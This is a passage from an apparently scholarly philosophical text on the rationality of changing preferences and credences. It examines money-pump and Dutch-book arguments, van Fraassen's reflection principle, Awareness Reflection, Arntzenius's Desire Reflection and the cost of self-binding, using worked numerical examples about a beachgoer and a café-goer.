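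The person who wanted two lamps to light at the same moment could accept everything de Blanc says about matching states and still refuse to translate her preference. A version of his method for continuous models would probably match "at the same moment" with "at the same moment by clocks on Earth", because the old and new theories make nearly the same predictions about anything she is likely to see. If she had wanted absolute simultaneity for its own sake, she might reply that she never cared about clocks on Earth. She could then give up the preference without violating any axiom.

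The designers of an artificial agent, by contrast, have a good reason to want a translation that keeps producing the results they wanted when they gave the agent its goal. For this purpose, De Blanc suggests that designers specify utilities for a model they understand and have them translated into all the others before they switch the agent on. That is a reason for the designers to build in a translation, but not a reason to call the agent irrational if it adopted new utilities instead.

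## Test the change for sure loss

With the methods so far, we can show that an agent who reverses a preference for no reason has made a mistake only if we assume that she should stay close to her old attitudes. Money pumps and Dutch books seem to let us criticize her without that assumption, since even an agent who doesn't care about consistency does not want to pay for what she could have had for free.

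### A pump with two trades

In the earlier example, an outgoing person lost her taste for company after a letter. Before the letter, the café was worth 7.2 to her and the library 4.8. Afterwards, the café was worth 2.4 and the library 3.6. Suppose a unit of money is worth one unit of desirability to her on both days, and she starts with a booking for the library.

1. A trader offers her a café booking in exchange for the library booking and a fee of 1. She prefers the café by 2.4, so she accepts.
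2. The letter arrives, and her ranking reverses.
3. The trader offers to swap the bookings back for another fee of 1. She now prefers the library by 1.2, so she accepts.

She ends up with the library booking she started with and is 2 poorer. Each trade was an improvement by her preferences at the time, yet on both days she would rather have had the booking and the 2 than the booking alone.

The loss does not by itself show irrationality, because someone who merely learns something can lose in the same way. When the beachgoer valued the beach at 5.4 and a day at home at 5, she could reasonably have paid 0.3 to swap a day at home for a trip to the beach. If she then heard that it would not be sunny, she would value the trip at about 2.3 and pay another 0.3 to swap back. She would have lost 0.6 even though she conditionalized correctly. With better news, she would have kept the trip and been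 glad she did. The loss is a sign of irrationality only if it was certain from the start, which depends on what she and the trader knew.

Suppose neither she nor the trader expected the letter. Then the trader's second fee was luck. If the letter had not come, she would have paid 1 to get an evening she valued 2.4 more.

Suppose instead that the trader knew about the letter and she did not. His sure profit would then come from his information, not from a flaw in her preferences. *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) and *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) both exclude such cases, because anyone can be exploited by someone who knows more.

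If she too knows that the change is coming, she can protect herself by backward induction, which means predicting her last choice and then working back to the present one. She predicts that after the letter she will pay to swap a café booking for a library one. If she buys the café booking now, she will therefore end up with the library booking and 2 less money than if she refuses, so she refuses. If she only suspects that the letter is coming, buying gains her 1.4 if it does not come and costs her 2 if it does, so she should buy as long as she thinks the letter is less than about 41% likely. Buying then risks a loss but does not guarantee one.

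### The Dutch book for conditionalization

The best-known argument from sure loss over time concerns credences, and it extends an older argument about credences at one time. As *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts, Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved that a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against anyone whose credences break the laws of probability. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in sun and 0.5 in no sun. If a fair price for a bet is her credence multiplied by the payout, she will sell a bet that pays 10 on sun for 4, and one that pays 10 on no sun for 5. She collects 9 and pays out 10 whatever the weather.

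Lewis's *Why conditionalize?* applied the sure-loss test to changes of credence. He wrote the paper in 1972 as a course handout, thinking the argument was already well known, and Paul Teller later published the argument with his permission.

Suppose that on Monday an agent has the beachgoer's credences of 0.4 in sun, 0.4 in cloud and 0.2 in some other weather, so that her credence in cloud given no sun is two thirds. But she follows a rule that will lower her credence in cloud to one half if she learns on Tuesday that there will be no sun. A bookmaker who knows her rule can proceed as follows:

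- On Monday he sells her a bet on no sun, which costs 3 and pays 5.
- On Monday he also sells her a conditional bet on cloud, which costs 20 and pays 30. If it is sunny, he refunds the price.
- On Tuesday, if she has learned that there will be no sun, he buys from her a bet on cloud that pays 30, for 15.

All three prices are fair by her credences when he offers the bets.

| | Cloud | Neither sun nor cloud | Sun |
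|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on no sun | +2 | +2 | −3 |
| Conditional bet on cloud | +10 | −20 | 0 |
| Bet on cloud, sold on Tuesday | −15 | +15 | no trade |
| Total | −3 | −3 | −3 |

In general, let E be the news, c her present credence in cloud given E, and r the credence in cloud that her rule prescribes after E. If r is lower than c, the bookmaker can use bets on cloud that pay S to guarantee her a loss of S · (c − r) · P(E), which here is 30 × 1/6 × 0.6 = 3. If r is higher, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet. The guaranteed loss disappears when r equals c, that is, when she conditionalizes.

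The bookmaker needs to know her rule in advance because he has to decide on Monday whether to sell the conditional bet or buy it. Suppose she has no rule, and her credence in cloud happens to rise to 0.8 when she learns that there will be no sun. He would have to pay 24 to buy the bet back, and she would end up 6 ahead. If her credence instead dropped to one half on a whim, she might lose money to a bookmaker who guessed right, but nobody who knew only what she knew on Monday could have been sure of profiting. So the argument counts against adopting a rule other than conditionalization, but not against an agent who changes her credences erratically.

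It does not apply directly to awareness growth either, because a bookmaker who prepared for the day she first thinks of mist would be relying on a possibility that only he had thought of.

### A bookmaker who keeps coming back

If the agent knows the bookmaker's plan, it seems she can refuse Monday's bets and stop the scheme. Isaac Levi raised this objection in 1988, and so did Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*.

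Brian Skyrms replied that the bookmaker may be persistent, meaning that he will make Tuesday's offer whatever she does on Monday. Suppose he also adds a reward of 0.5 for each bet she accepts. She knows that if there is no sun, she will sell him a bet on cloud on Tuesday for 15, though it is worth 20 by her Monday credences. Refusing Monday's bets would not prevent this sale, which gives her an expected loss of 0.6 × 5 = 3 before the reward. Monday's bets are fair, so they only turn that expected loss into a certain one, and the rewards make them slightly better than fair. She accepts them and ends up 1.5 poorer if there is no sun and 2 poorer if there is.

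Rabinowicz points out in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* that she can reach this result without backward induction if she believes that Monday's choice will affect neither Tuesday's offer nor her response to it.

A persistent trader can also exploit a foreseen reversal of preference. Suppose that a medicine our café-goer needs will reduce her desire for company from Tuesday on. She knows this, but on Monday she still wants to spend some of next month's evenings among people, because she thinks it is good for her whether she feels like it or not. Her desirabilities on Monday are those she had before the letter, and on Tuesday those she had after it. She now has five café vouchers and five library vouchers, and she values each evening separately. On Monday the trader will offer her a café voucher in exchange for a library voucher and a fee of 1, and on Tuesday the reverse swap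 for another fee of 1.

She knows that she will accept on Tuesday whatever she does on Monday, because she will have café vouchers to give up either way. If she also accepts on Monday, she will end up with five of each voucher and 2 less in money. If she refuses, she will end up with four café vouchers, six library vouchers and 1 less in money. By Monday's preferences the first result is better by 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, so she accepts. She ends up with the vouchers she started with and 2 less in money, as she foresaw.

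When she had a single booking, she could avoid the loss through foresight, because refusing the first trade left the trader with nothing to sell her on Tuesday. Foresight doesn't prevent the loss with the vouchers. But she would lose the same 2 if her taste for company were going to vanish for no reason, so the loss is little evidence of whether a change is reasonable.

### What a book against changed tastes would need

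We can bring the two-trade pump closer to Lewis's argument. Suppose that on Monday the agent thinks the letter is as likely to come as not. She prefers the café by 2.4 even on the supposition that it comes, but if it does come she will prefer the library by 1.2. Both she and the trader know this. On Monday he sells her a conditional swap for a fee of 1. If the letter comes, she gets the café booking, and if it doesn't, she keeps the library booking and he refunds the fee. He also sells her a bet that costs 1 and pays 2 if the letter comes. If it comes, she pays 1 for the swap and 1 to reverse it, and wins 1 on the bet. If it doesn't, she loses 1 on the bet. Either way she has the library booking and is 1 poorer.

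As in Lewis's argument, the trader has to know how she will respond to the news. He also needs a currency she minds losing both before and after the change. The two-trade pump rests on three comparisons. Before the change, she prefers the café with 1 unit less money to the library. After it, she prefers the library with 2 units less to the café with 1 unit less. She also prefers the library to the library with 2 units less. If she has this last preference at only one of the two times, we can call the result a loss only by siding with her earlier or her later preferences.

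The sure loss can be of something other than money. Gustafsson says that freely losing money is not irrational if you do not prefer having more of it, and that a pump needs only an outcome that is worse in some respect the agent cares about. If the agent is about to convert to a religion of poverty, the trader would have to take something else, such as hours of sleep. A very thorough revision might leave nothing suitable to take.

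Even if she wants money at both times, she may want it more at one time than at the other. Suppose that her desirabilities for the café and the library stay at 7.2 and 4.8, but she loses her job and money comes to matter twice as much to her. She pays 2 for the café booking beforehand. Afterwards she accepts 1.5 to take the library booking back, since 1.5 in money is now worth 3 to her and the café is better by only 2.4. She ends up 0.5 poorer, though she still prefers the café by the same amount. We can't tell from the trades alone whether her taste for company or her need for money has changed. To treat them as evidence about company, we have to assume that money mattered equally to her at both times.

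The goods must also be the same after the revision, or the second trade will not return her to where she began. Suppose you buy a bet that a tenant is singing in the shower, when Bob is the only tenant you have thought of. Later you realize that there may be another tenant, and you sell a bet on Bob. If the other tenant is singing, you win the first bet and owe nothing on the second, so the two do not cancel. We could not settle from your old preferences whether they should count as the same bet. The problem is worse for the person who wanted two lamps to light at the same moment. If she paid for absolute simultaneity and then accepted special relativity, she would no longer think the trader could deliver what she had bought, let alone take it back. He could exploit her only over something she identifies in the same way under both theories, such as the readings of clocks on Earth.

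### One loser or two?

In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen objected that a bookmaker can also profit from two people who merely disagree. Suppose Ann has a credence of two thirds in cloud and Ben has a credence of one half. The bookmaker sells Ann a bet that pays 30 if there is cloud for 20, and buys the same bet from Ben for 15. Ann and Ben together lose 5 whatever the weather, but neither is irrational and they have no duty to agree. The agent whose credence falls from two thirds on Monday to one half on Tuesday loses money in the same way, so it is unclear why her loss should show that she is irrational.

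The comparison also applies to preferences if the two people share a booking. Ann pays the trader to change it from the library to the café, and Ben pays him to change it back. They might benefit from talking to each other, but we would not call either one's taste a mistake.

Monday's agent and Tuesday's agent are one person with one bank account, so she has a reason to care about the combined result. But to infer that her attitudes on the two days should agree, we must also assume that a person's attitudes at different times ought to fit together, which is the diachronic norm the argument was supposed to establish.

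*Should we agree?* (2022) extends the parallel to a person who gives different credences to two logically equivalent propositions at one time. She is open to the same construction as two people who disagree about a single proposition. So the guaranteed loss does not by itself explain what is wrong in her case either, though the explanation is easier to find because she has to act on both credences at once.

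Levi's *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* rejects all arguments from loss over time. Rabinowicz quotes his reasoning at length. Someone who accepts a Dutch book whose bets are all offered at once could have refused them all, and would then have been better off whatever happened. An agent who faces a series of trades has no such option. On Monday she can accept or refuse Monday's offer, but she can only predict what she will do on Tuesday, so she never chooses an option while a better one is available. Levi compares her loss to a tax on having the preferences she has. Changing them just to avoid the tax would be sour grapes, which rationality does not require.

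Rabinowicz replies with a changed example, in which the agent could settle the whole series on Monday but leaves each decision until it comes up. The better course is then available to her, as it is to the victim of a Dutch book at one time. Levi answers that ignoring some of her options is enough to make her irrational. This seems too strict because, as Rabinowicz says, everyone ignores some options in nearly every decision.

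He himself argues that, among agents who are good at logic and want to be better off, only "disunified" ones are exploitable, meaning those who decide on each offer separately instead of deciding on all of them together. Money pumps and Dutch books therefore support only the conditional advice that you should satisfy these constraints if you are going to decide piecemeal. The advice has more force over time than at one time, because it is artificial to consider simultaneous bets separately, whereas we all leave later decisions until later.

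For preference change, the corresponding advice would be to avoid foreseen reversals if you make decisions one at a time and a persistent trader is around. The café-goer could follow it by giving up her medicine, which would be much worse for her than losing 2. Or she could drop Monday's preference for company next month, though she has a good reason for that preference. Rabinowicz agrees with Levi that it is unreasonable to avoid the tax no matter what, especially when a constraint has little appeal of its own.

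### The premise that preferences stay fixed

In his book, the most thorough recent defence of money-pump arguments, Gustafsson aims to show that cyclic preferences are irrational even for agents with foresight. Grüne-Yanoff's diner would have cyclic preferences if she came to prefer restaurant C to A while still preferring A to B and B to C.

Suppose she has a table at A. In the standard money pump, a trader offers her C for A, then B for C, and finally A⁻ for B, where A⁻ is a table at A minus a small fee. If she takes every offer, she ends up with the table she started with and has paid the fee. If she looks ahead, she sees that once she has B she will take A⁻. She prefers C to A⁻, so she stops at C and pays nothing.

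Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, showed that a persistent trader can overcome this defence by repeating any offer she refuses. Backward induction then leads her through all the trades. But this pump relies on her trusting herself to choose rationally even after she has chosen irrationally, which many philosophers find implausible. Gustafsson therefore prefers another design, in which any trade she accepts ends the series:

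1. She can trade A for A⁻ or go on.
2. She can trade A for B or go on.
3. She can trade A for C or keep A.

At the third step she would take C. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first step a choice between A⁻ and B, so she takes A⁻ and pays for a table she could have kept for free by refusing three times.

This is a strong argument against the diner's cyclic ranking, but Gustafsson states that the agent's preferences are "held constant throughout". If the diner expected to settle on the ranking C, A, B before the second step, she would predict continuing to the third step and taking C. At the first step she would then be choosing between A⁻ and C, so she would choose C and pay nothing.

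To the objection that agents must be free to revise their preferences, Gustafsson replies that revising them seems perfectly rational, and that if someone has to give up a cycle to escape the pump, the argument against the cycle has succeeded. This is a good defense of acyclicity, but it means the argument cannot also show that preferences should stay the same. A judge can use the pump to test the ranking the diner ends up with, but not her move from one acyclic ranking to another.

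Gustafsson's reply to Hedden relies on the same premise. Hedden compares the successive stages of an agent's life to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Rational players both defect, so a bad joint result does not show that either is irrational. Gustafsson answers that the players have different preferences, whereas the agent in his money pumps has the same preferences at every stage, so her successive selves should be able to avoid the loss. This answer does not apply when an agent's preferences reverse, because her earlier and later selves then have different preferences, so Hedden's comparison stands.

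Gustafsson also assumes that what is rational at each step depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, which defenders of resolute choice deny. Thoma (2017) observes in *Advice for the Steady* that an agent could escape the pump by adjusting her preferences for a while and keeping the cycle the rest of the time. On Thoma's view, the best instrumental argument against cycles applies only to agents who already want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across different choices. If she is right, even the case against cyclic preferences depends on some of the stability that one might have hoped to derive from it.

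### What exploitability could be a sign of

The best defence of these arguments is that a sure loss reveals an inconsistency in the agent's opinions. Christensen (1996) notes a common complaint that no clever bookmaker knows our credences and can compel us to bet. In a passage quoted in Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Lewis accepts that there are few such bookmakers and that we can refuse to deal with them. His objection is that their victim has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". In Levy's terms, exploitability indicates this fault but does not constitute it.

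One can try to show what is wrong with cyclic preferences without introducing a trader. In 2013 Gustafsson considered an agent who chooses once from all three options, and pointed out that whichever she takes, she prefers another. Levy objects that her preferences between pairs need not determine her choice among three. He borrows John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and home to Rome, because staying at home seems cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Offered all three, Maurice may happily choose Rome. Whoever is right about cycles, an agent whose ranking reverses between Monday and Tuesday does not have this problem, because she has a best option on each day.

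Her Monday opinions conflict with her Tuesday opinions only as anyone's do after a change of mind, which is not a contradiction in Lewis's sense. But the agent in his Dutch book already has a conflict on Monday. She values the bet on cloud at 20 on the supposition that there is no sun, yet she has adopted a rule by which she will value it at 15 if she learns only that. She can't explain the difference by the news, because her conditional credence already takes the news into account. Her plan conflicts with her conditional credence, and we can criticize her for this without any diachronic norm.

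Some philosophers doubt that every Dutch book over time reveals a fault of this kind. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* points out that a similar Dutch book exists for the reflection principle, which faces compelling counterexamples. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes that an agent is incoherent only if the bets she accepts as fair would lose her money under any interpretation of the claims involved. The bets on sun and no sun meet this condition, since they would still lose her money if we replaced "sun" with any other claim. The Dutch book for reflection fails this test, and whether the one for conditionalization passes remains open.

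Lewis's diagnosis extends to preferences if the agent has planned the change. Suppose that on Monday she prefers the café to the library, supposing the letter comes, but plans to prefer the library if it does. She then values the same swap, in the same circumstances, in two ways. She could remove the conflict either by dropping the plan or by deciding now that the library would be better if the letter came, so she need not keep her old taste. If she only predicts that the letter will change her, as she might predict the effect of a medicine, her opinion about which evening would be better does not contradict her opinion about what she will later prefer. If the letter takes her by surprise, she had no plan on Monday for her new preference to conflict with.

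## Compare present preferences with predicted ones

An agent may foresee an unplanned change in her preferences. Some philosophers have argued that she is irrational if her present preferences do not match those she expects to have later. Their arguments developed from a principle about credences, and most of the difficulties with that principle also arise for preferences.

### Trusting one's future credences

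Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in 1984. If P is an agent's present credence function and Q is one she may have at some later time, then for any proposition A,

P(A | my credences will be Q) = Q(A).

Suppose she wonders whether it will rain on Sunday. Conditional on her having a credence of 0.7 in rain by Saturday, her credence now should be 0.7. If she doesn't know what she will think, her present credence should be the average of her possible Saturday credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks Saturday's forecast is equally likely to leave her at 0.9 or 0.3, she should now be at 0.6.

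This is sensible if she expects to learn something by Saturday. In Maher's main counterexample, you expect your judgment to get worse. You are sure that you can't drive safely after ten drinks, and also sure that after ten drinks you would be certain that you could. If you know that you will have ten drinks tonight, the principle requires you to be certain now that you will be able to drive safely after them. One could reply that the drunk person would not be you, but Maher doubts that anyone believes ten drinks would make you a different person.

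Maher also shows that the principle could oblige you to take a drug. A bookmaker offers you $1 if you call a coin toss correctly and takes $2 from you if you don't. You think heads and tails are equally likely, so you decline. Then someone offers you a harmless drug that will make you certain of one result, though you can't tell in advance which. If you satisfied reflection, you would now believe that the drug would make you certain of the correct result, so you should take it and accept the bet. It is more reasonable to think that taking the drug amounts to picking a side at random.

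By contrast, suppose that your friend Persi can make the coin land as he likes and will tell you the result if you ask. Asking him will also make you certain of the result, but in this case you should satisfy reflection. Maher suggests that regarding a future change of credence as learning is the same thing as satisfying reflection with respect to it. If so, we can't use reflection to decide which changes to regard as learning.

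Van Fraassen supported the principle with a Dutch book, which Maher illustrates with the drinker. Suppose you think it 50% likely that you will have the ten drinks. A bookmaker first offers a bet in which you lose 1 if you stay sober. If you drink, you win 2 if you can't drive safely and lose 2 if you can. While sober, you give this bet an expected value of 0.5, so you take it. If you do drink, he offers a second bet, in which you win 1 if you can drive safely and lose 3 if you can't. You take that one too, and you end up 1 poorer in every case.

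Here too you could foresee the second bet and refuse the first, so, as Rabinowicz points out, the scheme needs a persistent bookmaker, who offers the second bet even if you refuse the first. Refusing the first bet then leaves you with an even chance of losing 3, so you do better to accept it and lose 1 for certain. But the loss comes from what you will do when drunk, and it is hard to see how it counts against your sober opinion.

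Van Fraassen also appealed to integrity. He thought that doubting your own future credences is like promising to marry someone while allowing that you might not go through with it. Maher answers that a credence commits you to certain choices only while you hold it, so doubting a future credence is more like thinking it would be a mistake to decide to marry this person. In a later defence, van Fraassen (1995) did not use Dutch books.

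### When a forecast deserves trust

The drinker's forecast is accurate, but she has no reason to adopt the opinions it describes. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, works out when an agent does have such a reason. Suppose she is certain that she will conditionalize on whatever she learns and that what she learns will be true, and suppose she also knows her own credences and can list in advance what she might learn. Reflection then follows from the laws of probability and is not an additional norm.

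Forgetting, like drink and drugs, can make these conditions fail. In an example Briggs takes from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will one day forget this dinner. Because you eat spaghetti one night in ten, your credence that you ate it tonight will then be only 0.1. You should not lower your credence now to match.

Briggs also shows how far to trust a partly reliable forecast. Suppose you are 90% confident that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so eloquent that you will believe him completely even if he is guessing. If you suppose that you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads should now be 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, since even a guess would be right half the time. In general, your credence on such a supposition should be the later credence minus the amount by which you expect it to exceed what your evidence will support.

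Someone who violates reflection therefore suspects that she will respond badly to her evidence. Briggs calls this self-doubt and distinguishes it from incoherence. If you are about to lose your memory or have ten drinks, you should doubt yourself.

### Awareness Reflection

Steele and Stefánsson apply reflection to an agent who expects to think of new possibilities. The beachgoer, for example, may expect to find out what kind of weather she has overlooked. They propose Awareness Reflection, the principle that if she predicts that nothing will happen between now and a later time except that she gains awareness, her present credence in any proposition should equal the credence she expects to have in it then.

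Their informal argument is that her later self will be just like her, except more aware. If she expects to give the missing weather a credence above 0.2 once she knows what it is, she should raise her credence now, because she has no reason to prefer her present opinion. The principle excludes cases like the ten drinks by definition, because the drinks would change more than her awareness.

More formally, let P⁺ be a credence function she might have once she is more aware. The principle is

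P(A | P⁺) = P⁺(A),

where P⁺ on the left stands for the proposition that her credences will be P⁺ and that nothing will have interfered with her thinking. If she can list the candidates P⁺₁, P⁺₂ and so on, and knows that one of them will be hers, it follows that

P(A) = Σᵢ P(P⁺ᵢ) · P⁺ᵢ(A).

This is stricter than Pettigrew's Weak Reflection Principle, which allows any weights, whereas here the weights are her own credences in the candidates.

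We can construct a Dutch book against anyone who breaches the principle. Suppose the beachgoer thinks it 50% likely that, once she knows what the missing weather is, her credence in sun will be 0.4. On that supposition, her present credence in sun is 0.6. Following Steele and Stefánsson's recipe, a bookmaker sells her three bets now:

- Bet 1 costs 0.3 and pays 1 if the forecast comes true and it is sunny.
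- Bet 2 costs 0.3 and pays 0.6 if the forecast does not come true.
- Bet 3 costs 0.1 and pays 0.2 if the forecast comes true.

If her credence in sun does become 0.4, he pays her 0.4 for a fourth bet that pays him 1 if it is sunny. Each price is fair by her credences at the time.

| | Forecast true, sunny | Forecast true, not sunny | Forecast false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
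| Bet 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Bet 3 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Bet 4 | −0.6 | +0.4 | no trade |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The bookmaker doesn't need to know about mist, because the bets concern only the sun and her own later credence, both of which she already has in mind. This removes the obstacle that kept Lewis's argument from applying to awareness growth. But he must be persistent, or she could foresee the fourth bet and refuse the first three.

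To test whether a Dutch book reveals incoherence, Briggs settles all the bets in every possible case, including cases in which the agent would not have made some of them, and checks whether the agent always loses. The beachgoer makes the fourth bet only if the forecast comes true. If we count it anyway in the case where the forecast fails and there is no sun, she comes out 0.3 ahead, so the book reveals only self-doubt.

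By this test, Lewis's book for conditionalization reveals incoherence, but only because Briggs assumes that whatever the agent learns is true, which excludes cases where Tuesday's news is false. I find the test less convincing than the diagnosis of self-doubt. Still, self-doubt is a fault in the beachgoer. Unlike the drinker, she has no reason to distrust her future self, because she is certain that nothing will happen to her except that she thinks of more possibilities.

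It is unclear whether anyone can be certain of this. In Briggs's derivation, the agent lists what she might learn and knows that she will conditionalize on it. The beachgoer can do neither with a kind of weather she has not thought of. She therefore needs another way to tell that she will respond well, and Steele and Stefánsson argue that there is no general rule for responding well to growing awareness. They suggest that she consider how she will form her new opinions and whether anything will disturb her thinking. This is easy enough with mist, but it would be much harder for a nineteenth-century physicist who expected a revolution in physics.

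### How much change the principle allows

Awareness Reflection concerns averages, so it allows an agent to expect large changes. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, the beachgoer gives sun and cloud a probability of 0.4 each. She thinks that once her awareness grows, she is equally likely to give sun 0.6 and cloud 0.2 or to give sun 0.2 and cloud 0.6. Each average is 0.4, as the principle requires. But she is certain that she will think one of them three times as likely as the other, although she now thinks them equally likely. She therefore predicts that she will violate Reverse Bayesianism, which requires the ratio to stay the same.

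If she instead planned to follow Reverse Bayesianism, she would satisfy Awareness Reflection, because she expects only to divide her catch-all, and the rule then requires her to keep all her old credences. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that Reverse Bayesianism requires more than their Dutch book argument supports.

They also say that an agent who expects such a swing will often act just like one who expects no change, as long as she cares only about her average later credence. This is true if she has to choose now. With the earlier utilities of 10 for a sunny beach, 2 for a cloudy one and 3 for the catch-all, the beach will later be worth either 7 or 3.8 to her. The average is 5.4, which is what the beach is worth now and more than the 5 for a day at home.

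But suppose she can wait until her awareness has grown. She would go to the beach in the first case and stay at home in the second, and this plan is worth 6 on average. She should accept a loss of up to 0.6 for the chance to wait, whereas someone who expects no change has no reason to accept any loss. Steele and Stefánsson describe another difference. Someone who dislikes uncertainty about her own later credences might stay at home rather than risk arriving at the beach just as she becomes convinced that it will be cloudy.

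### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He formulates a counterpart of van Fraassen's principle for desirabilities, which he calls Desire Reflection. Writing Des₁ for an agent's present desirabilities, Des₂ for her later ones and E₁ for her present expectation, we have

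Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X)).

The principle rules out preferring today to receive a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will prefer an orange for that same lunch. It allows foreseeable changes of taste. You may like bananas better than oranges today and know that tomorrow you will like oranges better.

Arntzenius links violations of the principle to the two-trade money pump. In his example, you would pay 10 cents today to change your order from orange juice to coffee, and you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to change it back. He grants that foresight could protect you from the pump, but he still finds such a switch "deeply worrying", as he does intransitive preferences.

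A mismatch between present and predicted preferences is less worrying when we know its cause. The café-goer who had to take a medicine violates Desire Reflection because she still wants to spend some of next month's evenings among people, which she thinks is good for her. If rationality required Desire Reflection, she would have to give up her opinion about what is good for her because of a side effect.

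Arntzenius relies only on Weak Desire Reflection, not on the general principle. The weak version says that conditionalizing on new evidence should not by itself lead an agent to breach the general principle. He asks you to imagine a friend with the same initial credences and utilities as you, who has since learned more. The friend may not tell you what he has learned, but he may advise you what to do. You should surely take his advice, and for the same reason you should defer to your later self if she will differ from you only in being better informed.

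This is a good argument, but it assumes that the friend has the same utilities as you. If he had come to like oranges while you still liked bananas, his choice of an orange would give you no reason to want one. So the argument does not extend to a later self whose tastes have changed.

#### A problem of scale

Desire Reflection also requires comparing desirabilities at two times, but an agent's preferences alone do not provide a common scale. Arntzenius takes no position on whether such comparisons make sense. He requires only that the equation hold under some permissible assignment of numbers.

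If nothing else determines how the scales compare, this requirement is weak for any single pair of options. Suppose you now prefer coffee to juice but think it 99% likely that you will prefer juice. We could choose a scale for the remaining 1% on which coffee is so much better that the average still favours coffee. This would be impossible only if you were certain to prefer juice. The requirement is stronger in cases like the beach, where the agent's utilities for familiar outcomes, such as a sunny beach, stay the same and so fix a common scale.

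#### Desirability and evidence

Even Weak Desire Reflection is controversial, because an agent who follows Jeffrey's theory can violate it. Arntzenius shows this with a version of Newcomb's puzzle. Mary can take only box A or both A and B. Box B contains $1. A predictor whom she considers 90% reliable has put $10 in box A if he predicted that she would take only A, and nothing if he predicted that she would take both. Jeffrey's formula weights each outcome by her credence in it given the act. Taking A alone is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.

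Mary types her choice into a computer. Before anyone reads it, she sees what is in the boxes, though by then she no longer completely trusts her memory of what she typed. If box A is empty, she now values taking both at 1 and taking A at 0. If it contains $10, she values taking both at 11 and taking A at 10. Before looking, she prefers taking A, although she knows that she will prefer taking both whatever she sees. Causal decision theory weights outcomes by what her act could bring about, so it favours taking both from the start. It therefore satisfies the principle in this case, which Arntzenius takes as a reason to prefer it.

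The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing this argument, sketches a proof that reflection for belief entails reflection for desire whenever both are plausible. His principle for desire is conditional. On the supposition that A will have a desirability of x, A should have a desirability of x now. Mary satisfies this version because, on the supposition that she will see an empty box, she already values taking both boxes at 1.

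She violates only the version of reflection that averages over what she might see, because her credence that the box is empty depends on which act she supposes she performs. For credences, the conditional and averaged versions are equivalent under the conditions Steele and Stefánsson describe. For Jeffrey's desirabilities, one version can hold without the other if an act is evidence about what the agent will learn. Going to the beach is not evidence about the weather, so this problem does not affect the beachgoer.

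### Paying to bind oneself

Steele and Stefánsson limit reflection for preferences in much the same way as Arntzenius, but for growing awareness instead of new evidence. Under their principle of Preference Awareness Reflection, if you predict that your awareness will grow and nothing else will happen, you should not predict that your ranking of two actions will change. They do not claim that this holds for every predicted change.

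The principle follows from Awareness Reflection if the agent also expects to keep her preferences among risk-free outcomes. But that assumes much of what is in dispute, since thinking of a new possibility might reasonably change those preferences too. This is a reason to look for a direct argument.

They say that no traditional Dutch book will work. One reason is that the prices of the bets in a Dutch book depend on the agent's credences, and there may be nothing wrong with those. She may simply expect to change her mind about how pleasant a misty beach would be, and the weather can't settle a bet on that. A trader could instead offer her trades in the trips themselves, but this would be a two-trade money pump, which she could avoid by looking ahead.

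Steele and Stefánsson appeal instead to the cost of binding oneself. Suppose the beachgoer prefers the beach now but predicts that she will prefer to stay at home once she knows what the missing weather is. By her present preferences, she will then make the worse choice, so she should be willing to pay something now to remove the option of staying at home. They think there is something irrational about attitudes that expose her to this unnecessary expense.

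An example shows when she would pay. She expects to keep her present credences, including 0.2 in the catch-all. She thinks that when she discovers what the missing weather is, the beach in that weather is equally likely to be worth −1 or 7. The average is 3, the utility she gave the catch-all from the start.

| Value of the beach in the missing weather | Value of going to the beach | Value of staying at home | Her choice |
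|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.6 | 5 | Home |
| 7 | 6.2 | 5 | Beach |
| Average: 3 | 5.4 | 5 | Beach, if she must choose now |

Her ranking has an even chance of reversing, but she satisfies the principle because Steele and Stefánsson define a predicted preference by the expected utility that the agent expects each option to have, and the beach is still ahead at 5.4. She also has no wish to commit to the beach now, since that would be worth only 5.4, while waiting will give her 5 or 6.2, which averages 5.6.

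Suppose an agent is certain that the missing weather will turn out to be worth −1 but still values the beach at 5.4. She knows that she will come to value the beach at 4.6 and will stay at home, which is worth 5. By her present preferences, staying at home loses her 0.4, so she would give up as much as 0.4 to commit herself to the beach. By the preferences she knows she will have, she would be giving up 0.4 to get 4.6 when she could have had 5 without giving up anything.

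Her mistake is that she has not used the opinion she already has about the missing weather, which should lower her value for the beach. If she gave the catch-all a utility of −1, the beach would be worth 4.6 to her now, so she would prefer to stay at home and would have no reason to bind herself.

So an agent can think a reversal likely without predicting it in Steele and Stefánsson's sense. Suppose the beachgoer thinks it 80% likely that the beach in the missing weather will be worth 0.5 and 20% likely that it will be worth 13. The average is again 3, so the beach is again worth 5.4. But she is now 80% confident that she will come to value the beach at 4.9 and prefer to stay at home. A judge who asked only whether she had expected to switch would wrongly find her inconsistent.

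#### Is it always wrong to pay?

People often pay to limit their later choices without seeming irrational. Steele and Stefánsson's example is a man who remembers the sleepless nights of raising toddlers and has a vasectomy so that he can't act on a later temptation to have another child. In their view, he is better informed now than he will be later, because he now remembers those nights more vividly. The beachgoer, however, will know more later, so she is paying to act on less information.

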